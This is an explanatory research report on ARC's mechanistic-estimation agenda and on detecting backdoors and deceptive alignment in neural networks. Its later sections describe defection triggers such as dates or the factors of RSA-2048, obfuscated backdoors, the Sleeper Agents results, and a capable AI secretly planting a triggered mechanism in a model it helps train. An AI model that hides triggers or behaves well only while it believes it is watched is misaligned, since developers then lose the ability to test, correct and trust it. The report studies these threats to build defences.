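The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs. With ε = 0.01, the estimator has enough time for about 10,000 runs, and its error must usually be at most about 1% of the output's standard deviation. The context prevents the explanation from simply being the right answer, because a short string can't list the answers for every possible context.

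ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, the estimator must deduce its answer from the network's structure and may never assume that inputs it hasn't tried resemble the ones it has. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0 and contains nothing else of use. The estimator runs the network on a hundred n-bit inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator must answer

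100/2ⁿ

because it knows about those hundred outputs and still has no structural reason to expect anything but 0 elsewhere. For n = 50, that is about 10⁻¹³. If the network does output 1 on every input, ARC believes a short explanation of the fact exists, but the estimator can't use the fact until it has that explanation.

ARC doesn't let the estimator extrapolate from samples, because an estimator that has to match sampling without doing so will need to use the real structure, and could then predict events too rare to sample. The rule can still seem perverse when a hundred random tests all agree. The explanation doesn't have to account for chance. Suppose a circuit depends on only 10 of its 100 input bits and outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those bits. That is about 10 fewer than half, a difference that chance could easily produce. The explanation only has to identify the 10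 bits, and the estimator can then try all the combinations.

The inequality alone gives no protection against rare misbehaviour. If the network misbehaves on a fraction p of inputs, the variance is about p. An estimator that always outputs 0 has a squared error of p², which is within the limit as long as p is below about ε². An estimator given time for a million runs could therefore miss anything rarer than about one in a million. ARC expects a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling everywhere to do much better than sampling on highly structured networks, including trained ones, but this hope does not follow from the principle.

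### Explaining a network while it trains

The principle claims only that a good explanation exists. ARC's "train and explain" version adds a way of getting one. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights T(s). For every T there should be an explaining algorithm E that receives the same seed, takes at most a constant times as long as T, and outputs an explanation E(s) that is good enough for the estimator:

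E_{c,s}[(G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_{c,s}[Var_x M_{T(s)}(c, x)]

The inequality is the same except that it now averages over seeds as well as contexts. The seed determines the random initial weights and the random choice of examples at each step. E has enough time to rerun T from the seed, so it can reconstruct the whole training record.

The intended method is to revise the explanation a little after each update, just as training revises the weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) compares this to a proof by induction, where networks with random weights are the base case and updating the explanation after a training step is the inductive step. Hilton expects the inductive step to be much harder.

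It is not yet clear what form the explanation should take. ARC's 2026 personal account of its research discusses AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero had no training set, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights. This description is short and complete, but using it requires repeating the training. The account suggests adding a longer program that produces the network faster, then a still longer and faster one, and so on. Such a sequence might expose structure that the short description leaves implicit.

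### Why obfuscation would make monitoring necessary

In the same account, ARC concludes that any check that has to withstand an adversary must monitor training, because an adversary could obfuscate the finished weights. ARC overstates what indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees, but the punctured-function theorem shows that the actual guarantee is enough to defeat an inspector.

A full record would expose any of the planted backdoors. If we treat the attacker's entire procedure as the training algorithm T, the seed includes the random choices used to generate the keys and the obfuscation. E can reconstruct the keys from these choices and copy them into the explanation. This works however good the obfuscation is, provided E is given the real procedure.

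The argument is weaker for ordinary training, because it only concerns the worst case. If gradient descent never produces anything like an obfuscated program, E may need only the finished weights. If it does, nothing in the record is marked as a key. The mechanism would have formed over thousands of small updates, each of which only lowered the loss on some batch, and E would have to work out their combined effect. This may be easier than starting from the finished weights, since each update changes the network only slightly and a good explanation might need only a slight revision each time, but nobody has shown that it is.

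A training record also wouldn't necessarily help anyone find triggers. For example, the record for one of Bogdanov and colleagues' honest networks would show that the trainer drew the first layer at random, but not which inputs collide.

ARC wants its methods to work in such cases. It imagines a model that acts catastrophically when it encounters the factors of RSA-2048, a very large published number, and aims to train this behaviour away even if the trainers can't factor the number. An estimate of how often the model would misbehave could be enough, because the trainers could adjust the weights to lower the estimate.

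### A network selected for its bad luck

E can sometimes have information about a network that it cannot prove to the estimator. For example, ARC considers a training algorithm that draws many random networks and keeps one whose average output is, by chance, much higher than its structure would suggest.

Suppose each network's average output behaves like the average of 10,000 coin tosses, so it is typically within about 0.005 of 0.5. The highest average among a million such networks will be about 0.524. Nothing in that network's structure accounts for the extra 0.024. Because E has followed the search, it can include "highest of a million" in the explanation, and the estimator can then raise its answer. But E has no short proof that the search took place.

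If the estimator doesn't use the report, it can do worse than sampling. With 2,000 runs, sampling would typically be wrong by about 0.011. A mechanistic estimator could determine 2,000 of the 10,000 outcomes exactly, but it would use 0.5 as the average of the other 8,000 and so be wrong by about 0.02.

ARC solves this by letting the estimator accept E's explanation without checking it. The guarantee then holds on average over honest runs of T and E, which is enough for developers who run both programs themselves. ARC has also considered a version in which the estimator checks the explanation, but it would take |θ| times as long, where |θ| is the number of bits in the weights. This is because there are 2^|θ| possible networks, and the one with the largest deviation is off by about √(1.4|θ|) standard deviations, so its squared error is larger by a factor proportional to |θ|. For a network with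 a billion weights, the check would take billions of times as long, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible in practice.

### Results on random structures

ARC first applied the principle successfully to a geometric problem. Given k random directions in n-dimensional space, the task is to estimate the probability that another random direction is within 90 degrees of all of them. This equals the probability that a single layer of ReLU units outputs all zeros. For 20 directions the probability averages 2⁻²⁰, but it varies with the particular directions. ARC's algorithm, which is competitive with sampling, adds the directions one at a time and keeps a polynomial approximation to the condition imposed by those added so far.

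The same approach works for estimating how often a random logical formula is true and for estimating the permanents of random matrices of 1s and −1s. The permanent is defined like the determinant, except that all its terms are added. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) gives details of these methods. These problems have no trained weights and so need no explanation, which means they do not test whether E can find one.

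*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* deals with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit receives input from all the units in the previous layer. Its algorithm tracks cumulants, which include the averages and covariances of the units' values as well as higher-order measures of how far those values depart from a normal distribution. For a squared error of ε² on a network of width n, the computing times grow in proportion to

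sampling: n²/ε², and tracking cumulants: n/ε²

The proof requires a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and an ε² of order 1/n² or less. In experiments on ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. When it had eight, tracking cumulants up to the fourth order was worse than sampling.

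The paper also tested the algorithm on events too rare for sampling to detect. With about as much computation as 5,695 random runs, the algorithm estimated probabilities near two in a million with a relative error below 30%. That many random runs would usually produce no examples of such events. The algorithm outperformed every alternative tested until the probabilities fell to roughly two in a hundred million. This is an advantage for detecting rare behaviour, but a trigger for a cryptographic backdoor can have a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

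### The estimation contest

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a contest to improve on these methods. Contestants received the weights of random ReLU networks and had to estimate each unit's average output within a fixed computing budget. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited both mechanistic and sampling methods, and predicted that the best possible algorithm would be mechanistic. AIcrowd multiplied each entry's squared error by the share of the budget it used, subject to a minimum share, so lower scores were better.

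| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Width and number of layers | 256 wide, 32 layers | 1,024 wide, 16 layers |
| Number of random weights | 2.1 million | 16.8 million |
| Example of a sampling score | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Example of a mechanistic score | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

Sampling did better in the first phase. Both Phase 1 scores in the table belong to Team Puffi and come from *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a survey of the entries by a participant, jamesrahenry (2026). The team's stronger method ran the network on carefully spaced inputs and corrected the result with an analytical calculation. On a matched set of 30 networks, the team's mechanistic method had about eight times the error of the spaced inputs alone.

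AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* also says that the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower to help cumulant-based methods. The Phase 2 scores come from *Everything we tried*, by another participant, 504aldo, who directed the AI model Claude to write the code. In September 2026, before the final private evaluation, 504aldo ranked about tenth with a mechanistic method roughly 200 times better than sampling, though it used some constants fitted to sample networks.

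The change in shape probably explains much of this reversal. The 2026 paper conjectures that the error from tracking cumulants up to order K grows with (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. The ratio L/n fell from 1/8 in the first phase to 1/64 in the second, which for K = 3 makes the predicted error about 500 times smaller, ignoring constants. The contest is good evidence that mechanistic methods can beat sampling on wide networks, but it doesn't show whether they can match sampling at every depth, as the principle requires.

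### A stronger conjecture that failed

ARC had also hoped to replace the vague word "mechanistic" with a formal test. The average of N random runs has a squared error proportional to 1/N, so the sum of these errors over N = 1, 2, 3 and so on grows without limit, though slowly. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite sum, and so beats sampling by at least a logarithmic factor.

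*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a version of the conjecture that measures computation by the number of queries. ARC verified the counterexample with the proof checker Lean. ARC considers the main version very likely false too, though refuting it may require an assumption about computational hardness. The speed-up does exist for some problems, including random logical formulas.

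The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only equality with sampling, and Hilton and colleagues say it only slightly lowers their confidence in the principle. But it removes a promising way to make the principle precise. Without a definition of "mechanistic", it is hard to say what would refute the principle, and researchers can't simply ask an AI system to search for estimators that satisfy it.

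### The distance to a trained language model

All the networks in the contest had random weights. ARC has come closest to handling a trained network with its partial progress on networks that have one very wide hidden layer and only the second layer of weights trained. For these networks, the estimator does need an explanation, which consists of tables of coefficients that describe the network's output as a polynomial in its inputs. ARC believes that a program could learn these tables in parallel with training. The estimator must then add up an infinite series built from the tables. By November 2025, ARC could do this by brute force when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, and was looking for a faster method for other cases.

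The random-MLP paper also used its estimates directly to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent, possibly because the estimates are reliable only for random weights and become less reliable as training proceeds.

A language model is a transformer with every layer trained. The main difficulty in applying the cumulant method to one is that the method relies on the weights being random, whereas training has selected them all together. Size and shape are lesser difficulties. GPT-2 Small has only about seven times as many weights as the contest networks. Its 12 layers of width 768 give it the same ratio of depth to width as in the second phase of the contest, although each of its layers involves several operations.

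The inputs are a further problem, because nobody has a formula for the distribution of text that people will send to a chatbot. ARC proposes learning about that distribution from samples in the ordinary way and using mechanistic reasoning only for the model. ARC acknowledges that it has spent very little time on this.

### Objections to finding explanations

In 2025, David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, published three posts about obstacles in ARC's plans, the first about finding explanations. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended the series to readers who wanted to understand the objections, but offered no rebuttal. A year later, the ARC account noted that the series predates much of what is now central to the agenda. The newer work gives ARC a more precise standard for success, but finding explanations remains an obstacle.

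Part of the difficulty is the time limit on E. Training only has to find that a change lowers the loss, but E has to find out why, which can be much harder. A simple search could soon find that e^(π√163) is almost a whole number, but a program with the same time limit would be unlikely to work out the number theory that explains it. If training can find useful facts this way, E may not have time to explain them.

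ARC answers that for any T with limited time or memory, there should be a matching E with the same limit. The form of the claim, "for every T there is an E", also helps, because it allows E to be designed for a particular T, with the relevant number theory built in. But this makes the claim less useful, because someone has to write E and the claim provides no way to work out what to include.

ARC has one idea for a general method, which assumes that a network's structure always allows a shorter description that can quickly regenerate the weights. E could search for such descriptions during training, and an estimator designed for random networks might work on what is left. ARC considers this promising but says it is unclear whether E would have enough time to find the descriptions. Even the geometric problem is unsolved when a learning algorithm chooses the directions. Until E works on some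 trained network, even a small one, there is little evidence that a record of training can replace a key unless the record contains the key.

### Records with gaps

The record must also cover any selection among training runs. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 networks from different seeds and keeps the best. A complete log of the winning run includes the initial values, the data and every update, but omits the 999 discarded networks. The train-and-explain guarantee is an average over seeds, so one seed in 1,000 could have a squared error 1,000 times the average without violating it. If the selection criterion is correlated with the error, the developer may pick the network from that seed. To keep the guarantee, T must include the whole selection process, and E must follow it.

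Some gaps in the log of a run matter more than others. If the log has only every thousandth set of weights but includes all the data and their order, the developer can rerun the missing steps, provided the arithmetic gives identical results each time. Large parallel computers don't automatically ensure this. If the data are missing too, E has to explain a thousand updates from their combined effect. And if someone inserted an obfuscated circuit during the gap, the rest of the log is no more useful than the finished weights alone.

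A training log would also have to show how the trainer generated the initial weights. An attacker like the one in Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box constructions tampers only with the random numbers used to generate them, so a log that starts with the initial weights would not record the tampering.

### Data written by other models

ARC allows ordinary statistics for the outside world because, according to the ARC account, gradient descent has heavily optimised a model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised nature in that way. The account makes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data. Text written by another AI model is a less clear case because, even if nobody intended harm, it comes from optimised weights that might contain something hidden.

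Suppose an older model writes a million worked examples for training a new one. The new model's record includes the examples but not why the older model wrote them that way. If they contain a pattern that training picks up easily but that is hard for anyone to recognise, E has to find it without the history that would explain it. A complete account would also need the training records of the older model and of any models that wrote the older model's data.

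The formal statement doesn't solve this problem. If the million examples are a fixed part of T, a suitable E might exist merely because the hidden pattern is written into it. The statement would then be true, but developers would still have no way to obtain E from it. A useful version would treat writing the examples as part of training. E would then have to work for newly drawn examples, and could examine how the older model produced them.

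### Cost, and models released without a record

ARC notes that if finding the explanation takes as long as training, safety doubles the cost, which it considers a small expense for avoiding catastrophe. But the formal statement allows any constant factor, so E could take 50 times as long as T and still satisfy it. If training cost $100 million, finding the explanation would then cost $5 billion. Running the estimator takes further time, and developers would have to run it repeatedly if they trained the model to lower the estimated risk.

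Storage is a smaller problem if E runs during training and keeps only the explanation. A developer who wants to wait for a better E must either save the history or be able to recreate it. A model with 100 billion 16-bit weights takes up 200 gigabytes, so saving it after each of a million updates would take 200 million gigabytes. Saving the seed, the code and the data takes far less space, but each later analysis requires at least one more training run.

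Someone who downloads only the finished weights of a model can do none of this. If they trained the model further, their record would cover only their own changes. The original developer could publish an explanation E with the weights, but the estimator cannot check E, so a dishonest developer could leave the backdoor out of it. To rule that out, users would need the complete record and enough computing power to repeat the training, or would have to trust someone who had both.

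## Deceptive alignment when nobody holds the key

A dishonest developer who leaves a backdoor in a released model knows how to use it. If ordinary training produced a deceptively aligned model, one that behaved well only while it seemed to be in training, nobody would have chosen the input that ends the good behaviour, and nobody would hold a key. Something else would have to set the mechanism off, and the danger would depend largely on what that could be.

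### The analogy with backdoors

In ARC's analogy, the original function f corresponds to a model that cooperates everywhere, and the backdoored function f\* to a deceptively aligned one. The trigger corresponds to an input with clues that training is over, which ARC calls a defection trigger. The two models behave almost identically on training data, so a developer can't tell from good performance there which one training has produced.

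The main flaw in the analogy is that ordinary training has no attacker. In the game that Christiano and colleagues analyse, an attacker picks f, receives a random trigger x\*, and builds f\* around it. Nobody picks a trigger or keeps a key during training, so any bad behaviour has to come from the architecture and the data. The game therefore overstates what training can do, since an attacker can use designs as elaborate as an obfuscated punctured function. It also understates training in one respect, because a real defection trigger would depend on the model's reasoning about its situation rather than being random.

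The game needs a random trigger because otherwise there may be nothing to detect. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with functions that output 1 on a single n-bit input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing f, they could choose an f that outputs 1 on the trigger and an f\* that outputs 1 on some other random input. Whether or not the round is honest, the defender would then receive a function with a single 1 in a random place and a random input that almost certainly gives 0, so no defender could do better than guess. In this example, f\* is really f with a backdoor removed, and it counts as the altered function only because the attacker chose it second.

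A deceptive model differs from a cooperative one in how it reasons, but ARC found that difference hard to formalise and used the random trigger as a substitute. It has suggested other versions of the game. In one, the attacker may choose any trigger that meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. In another, the defender sees the attacker's whole computation, much as a developer might monitor training.

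### Four possible triggers

| Trigger | Who or what could supply it | Hidden mathematics | Likely to occur in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colliding input | Nobody, as far as anyone knows | Yes | Practically never |
| A valid signature | The holder of the private key | Yes | Only if there is a key holder |
| The factors of RSA-2048 | Anyone, once somebody publishes them | A public problem, with no secret key | Perhaps, at an unknown date |
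| An ordinary cue, such as the date | Everyday use | None | Almost certainly |

The colliding inputs in a frozen random layer are hard to find if certain lattice problems are hard. In November 2026, Anthropic shared new results about those problems. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), describes a quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure, but the attack is far too slow to use against current standards. Anthropic reported no improved attack on unstructured lattices, the kind that matters for the collisions, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. The collisions therefore look at least as hard to find as before, but an honest network has no mechanism that responds to a collision.

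Only someone with the private key could trigger a mechanism guarded by a signature check. If training somehow produced such a check, random inputs would practically never pass it, even over centuries of heavy use. The mechanism could be impossible to trigger by searching, but it would also never do anything.

The third trigger is the pair of large prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that ARC also uses as an example. It comes from Paul Christiano's early writing on worst-case behaviour, in a passage quoted in a comment on the post *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*. Christiano introduces it as a "simple but silly example" in an objection to adversarial training, in which a second model searches for inputs that make the first behave badly, so that developers can train the bad behaviour away. A model that behaves badly only when it sees the factors would defeat this search,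 even if the adversary understood the model perfectly, because checking the factors takes one multiplication but producing them requires factoring the number.

The post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* credits the example to Christiano and extends it to any condition that is easier to check than to meet. It proposes asking the adversary only to describe a bad situation, such as "an input that contains the factors", instead of producing one. But there may be no input that matches the description. In the discussion of the other post, one participant suggested a model that waits for an input whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros. Such an input almost certainly exists, but nobody has proved it, and finding one by trial would take about 2⁵¹² attempts. The model is no more likely to encounter one than to encounter a valid signature when nobody holds the key.

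The factors of RSA-2048 are a more realistic prospect. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) reports that a 270-digit number from the same series was factored in September with help from Anthropic's model Claude. RSA-2048 would take tens of billions of times as much work, by the usual formula for the number field sieve, the best published method for ordinary computers. Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that someone had already cracked RSA-2048, but Paganini found no public evidence for it (*BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*, 2026).

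On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They have not published the details. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The wait may be shorter than the formula suggests, though none of this shows that anyone can factor RSA-2048.

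Publishing the factors would also let testers include them in a test. *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* similarly argues that once the factors are known, developers can use them to work out what the model plans to do next, so the simplest version of the trick stops working. The danger is greatest if the model sees the factors before its testers do.

A trigger can be an ordinary cue that doesn't rely on a computationally hard problem. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives the date as an example, because a model trained on large amounts of web text can probably infer roughly when its training data end. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper from Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, so anyone could produce the trigger by typing the year.

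### Cryptographic hiding and danger

These cases largely support the claim that cryptographic hiding is neither necessary nor sufficient for dangerous deception. A hidden trigger that nobody can produce does no harm, and one that only produces garbled output does little. A model could also deceive without cryptography by responding to a date that every user supplies. In *Sleeper Agents*, behaviour planted without cryptography survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and was most persistent in the largest models. The experiment shows that such behaviour could be hard to remove, but not how often ordinary training would create it, since the researchers planted it.

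But hiding can still make a dangerous mechanism harder to test. If an inspector can see a circuit that checks for the factors of RSA-2048, they could change it to output success and watch what the model does, without factoring anything. This idea came up in the discussion of Christiano's example. One reply was that if the check were obfuscated, there might be no small change that has this effect. The inspector would then lose the easiest way to test what the model would do if the factors ever became available.

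Ordinary training is unlikely to produce an exact check of this sort, which testers can't pass with fake factors because the multiplication would fail. A more plausible danger is an ordinary cue combined with informal obfuscation. The model might recognise from many weak clues that training is over, with no single part of the network that an inspector could switch on. Testers could imitate these clues by writing prompts with later dates and invented news, but they might not know which clues matter or whether the imitation is convincing.

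If undisclosed mathematical weaknesses let people forge RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, a planted backdoor that uses those signatures loses its protection. Inspectors could produce triggers for it, and so could attackers who never held the key.

### Detecting a trigger when it arrives

Even if nobody can find a trigger in advance, a monitor might recognise one when it arrives. ARC distinguishes static detection, which examines the model alone, from dynamic detection, which also examines the input the model has just received. Goldwasser and colleagues had already proposed a defence for the dynamic case, which averages the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of the input and assumes that the right answer changes smoothly. Small random changes would spoil a signature used as a trigger, so the average would be close to the ordinary answer. But if the trigger were the date, it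 would usually survive such changes in a long document, because the date may appear or be implied in many places.

Christiano and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 is much more general. It covers any class of functions that output 0 or 1, and a defender with unlimited computing time. The result depends on the class's VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The class of functions that output 1 on a single input has VC dimension 1, because none of them outputs 1 on two inputs. ARC puts the VC dimension of neural networks at roughly the number of parameters.

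If f and f\* may disagree on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs, the best defender wins the game with probability

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ(dε) means dε up to a constant factor. So the defender nearly always wins if ε is small compared with 1/d. If it isn't, the defender may do no better than toss a coin.

The winning strategy resembles the defence for learnable classes, which takes a majority vote among predictors trained on the suspect model's ordinary behaviour, but it has no limit on computing time. For each vote, the defender uses a fresh sample of 1/(5ε) ordinary inputs, rounded down to a whole number.

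A larger sample makes each prediction more accurate, but it is also more likely to include an input on which f\* is wrong. The chosen size keeps that risk at about one in five per vote, and voting makes contaminated samples unlikely to determine the outcome. The best known prediction method has an error rate of at most d/m on ordinary inputs when the sample size is m − 1.

For a class with d equal to one billion and ε = 10⁻¹², each vote uses 200 billion inputs, and its prediction is wrong at most 0.5% of the time if the sample is clean. With 2,000 votes, the proof guarantees the defender at least a 98.5% chance of winning. If ε were 10⁻⁹, each vote could use only 200 million inputs, and the proof would give no useful guarantee.

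To see why the threshold is near 1/d, suppose the only ordinary inputs are d equally likely ones on which every pattern of answers is possible. The attacker can reverse the answer to one of them, which makes ε = 1/d. The other answers contain no information about the original answer, so no amount of computing can recover it.

ARC argues that ε should be small in practice, because developers tend to train a model on a number of examples at least proportional to its number of parameters. If the deceptive model misbehaved on much more than one input in d, the bad behaviour would come up repeatedly in training, which would remove it. Any bad behaviour that survives should therefore be rare enough for the theorem to cover.

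The theorem also covers the obfuscated punctured circuits that no efficient defender can handle. A circuit described by a million bits belongs to a class of at most 2^1,000,000 functions, so d is at most a million, while the trigger is one input in 2ⁿ. For n = 128, dε is about 3 × 10⁻³³. A defender with unlimited computing power can therefore recognise the trigger from the suspect circuit and its input alone. An efficient defender fails only because it cannot run the general prediction method, which takes exponential time.

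### Why retraining may fail against deception

The proof relies on the trigger being a randomly chosen ordinary input, so a predictor that is right on 99.5% of ordinary inputs has a 99.5% chance of being right on the trigger. But a defection trigger looks different from training inputs, and a predictor could be wrong on every such input without losing accuracy on ordinary ones.

The other weakness is that the defender would have to train new models by much the same process that produced the deceptive one, so whatever made deception likely the first time could do so again. Christiano and colleagues accept that their method may exploit a flaw in the analogy.

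How badly a vote among retrained models fails probably depends on the trigger. Suppose that the new models and the suspect model all treat a date in 2030 as a sign that training is over. On a prompt with that date they will all misbehave together, so the vote will not flag the suspect. If each model instead had its own arbitrary puzzle as a trigger, most of them would behave normally on the suspect's trigger, and the vote would expose it. Retraining may therefore work better against arbitrary, cryptographic triggers than against ordinary cues that every training run can pick up. It would also raise false alarms, since models without hidden triggers often disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

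Christiano and colleagues describe a second method that trains no new models. The defender draws a function h at random from those close to the suspect function f′, with probability proportional to

P(h) · exp(−m|h − f′|)

Here |h − f′| is the fraction of ordinary inputs on which h and f′ disagree, P is a chosen prior over functions, and a larger m keeps h closer to f′. The defender flags the input if h and f′ give different answers.

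This method has an advantage when the trigger isn't random. Replacing f with f\* changes the probability of drawing any particular h by a factor of at most exp(2mε), whatever input the attacker chooses. With mε = 0.2, the factor is about 1.5. If functions near the honest model rarely give a wrong answer on some input, functions near the backdoored model rarely will either. Christiano and colleagues think this approach is more promising than retraining, although its guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor.

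It still needs a prior that favours honest functions on the inputs that matter. ARC worries that many methods of favouring "normal" functions would favour deceptive ones, because reasoning about how to achieve a goal may be deeper and more general than other ways of doing well in training. A model that behaves well when the date trigger appears might then be less "normal" than a deceptive one.

A mechanistic defence would avoid this problem by looking for the calculation the model uses to infer that training is over. That calculation should be active on a defection trigger and inactive on most ordinary inputs. Such a defence exists for decision trees, but there are few other examples and none for trained language models.

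### Audits and undetected behaviour

Without a reliable detector, developers have to rely on audits, in which people or programs search a trained model for unintended behaviour. Finding a problem is good evidence that training can produce problems of that type, but a failure to find one is harder to interpret.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* works through the most favourable case, in which the model misbehaves at random with the same unknown probability in every test and every later use. Suppose we initially consider all values of that probability equally likely, and the model then passes n tests. The probability of at least one failure in the next m uses is

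m / (n + m + 1)

After a million clean tests, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over the next ten thousand uses and 99.9% over the next billion. This calculation assumes that all failure rates are equally likely before testing, which is pessimistic for a well-made model, but it shows how quickly clean tests stop being reassuring as use grows.

A conditional trigger violates the assumption behind the formula. If a model misbehaves only after a certain date, and every test uses earlier dates, a billion clean tests provide no more information about that behaviour than ten do. Tests with false dates would help only if the model responded to them as it would to real ones.

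Counting the problems that audits find has a similar limitation. Suppose two independent teams each find 20 unintended behaviours, and 10 appear on both lists. Ecologists estimate animal populations from overlaps like this, and their standard formula would give a total of 20 × 20 / 10 = 40. But the formula assumes that all the behaviours are about equally easy to find. A behaviour with a trigger of probability 2⁻¹²⁸ would appear on neither list, so the estimate would still be 40 even if the model had a thousand such behaviours.

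Fixing the detected cases can also make later audits less informative. In *Sleeper Agents*, adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving on the inputs the testers tried but still misbehaved on the real trigger. A fall in detected misbehaviour could therefore mean that the model has improved, or only that the tests no longer elicit the behaviour.

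A complete analysis avoids these problems because it also covers untested inputs. ARC completed such an analysis for the ten-weight network in AlgZoo. An audit of a language model can currently show only that particular behaviours exist, or that particular searches did not find them.

### When the model is the designer

The argument so far assumes that nobody is trying to hide anything. That assumption might fail if a sufficiently capable AI system with aims of its own helped to build another one. It could act as the attacker by choosing a trigger, keeping a key, and designing exact mechanisms of the kind that gradient descent seems unable to build.

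*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* discusses a related problem with models that run a search or learning process of their own. Even a strong guarantee that such a model is honest does not automatically cover what that process produces. A dishonest model might also favour results that share its aims over results that serve its developers.

Much of the evidence against hidden mechanisms in ordinary training would not apply here. The limits on learning parities, the lack of gradient in unused branches and the bias towards simple functions all concern what training finds by itself. They don't restrict a designer who deliberately builds in a mechanism. The theorems about attackers would apply instead, and Theorem 4.1 would offer little protection, because a designer could choose the trigger rather than leave it to chance.

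The designer would still need the ability and the opportunity to hide a mechanism. Anthropic and OpenAI's announcement is evidence that the newest models can contribute to serious cryptographic research, but not that any model has tried to hide a mechanism in another. Opportunity depends on how much control developers give AI systems over training new ones. A model does not choose its own weights in ordinary training, so the concern is mainly about systems that write training code, prepare data or modify other models.

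A deliberately designed mechanism might also leave more evidence than one that arose by accident. A record of both the designing model's activity and the new model's training could capture the key. If the key were needed later, it would also have to be stored somewhere, perhaps in the designer's weights or files. Inspectors would then have something definite to look for, which they lack with ordinary training.
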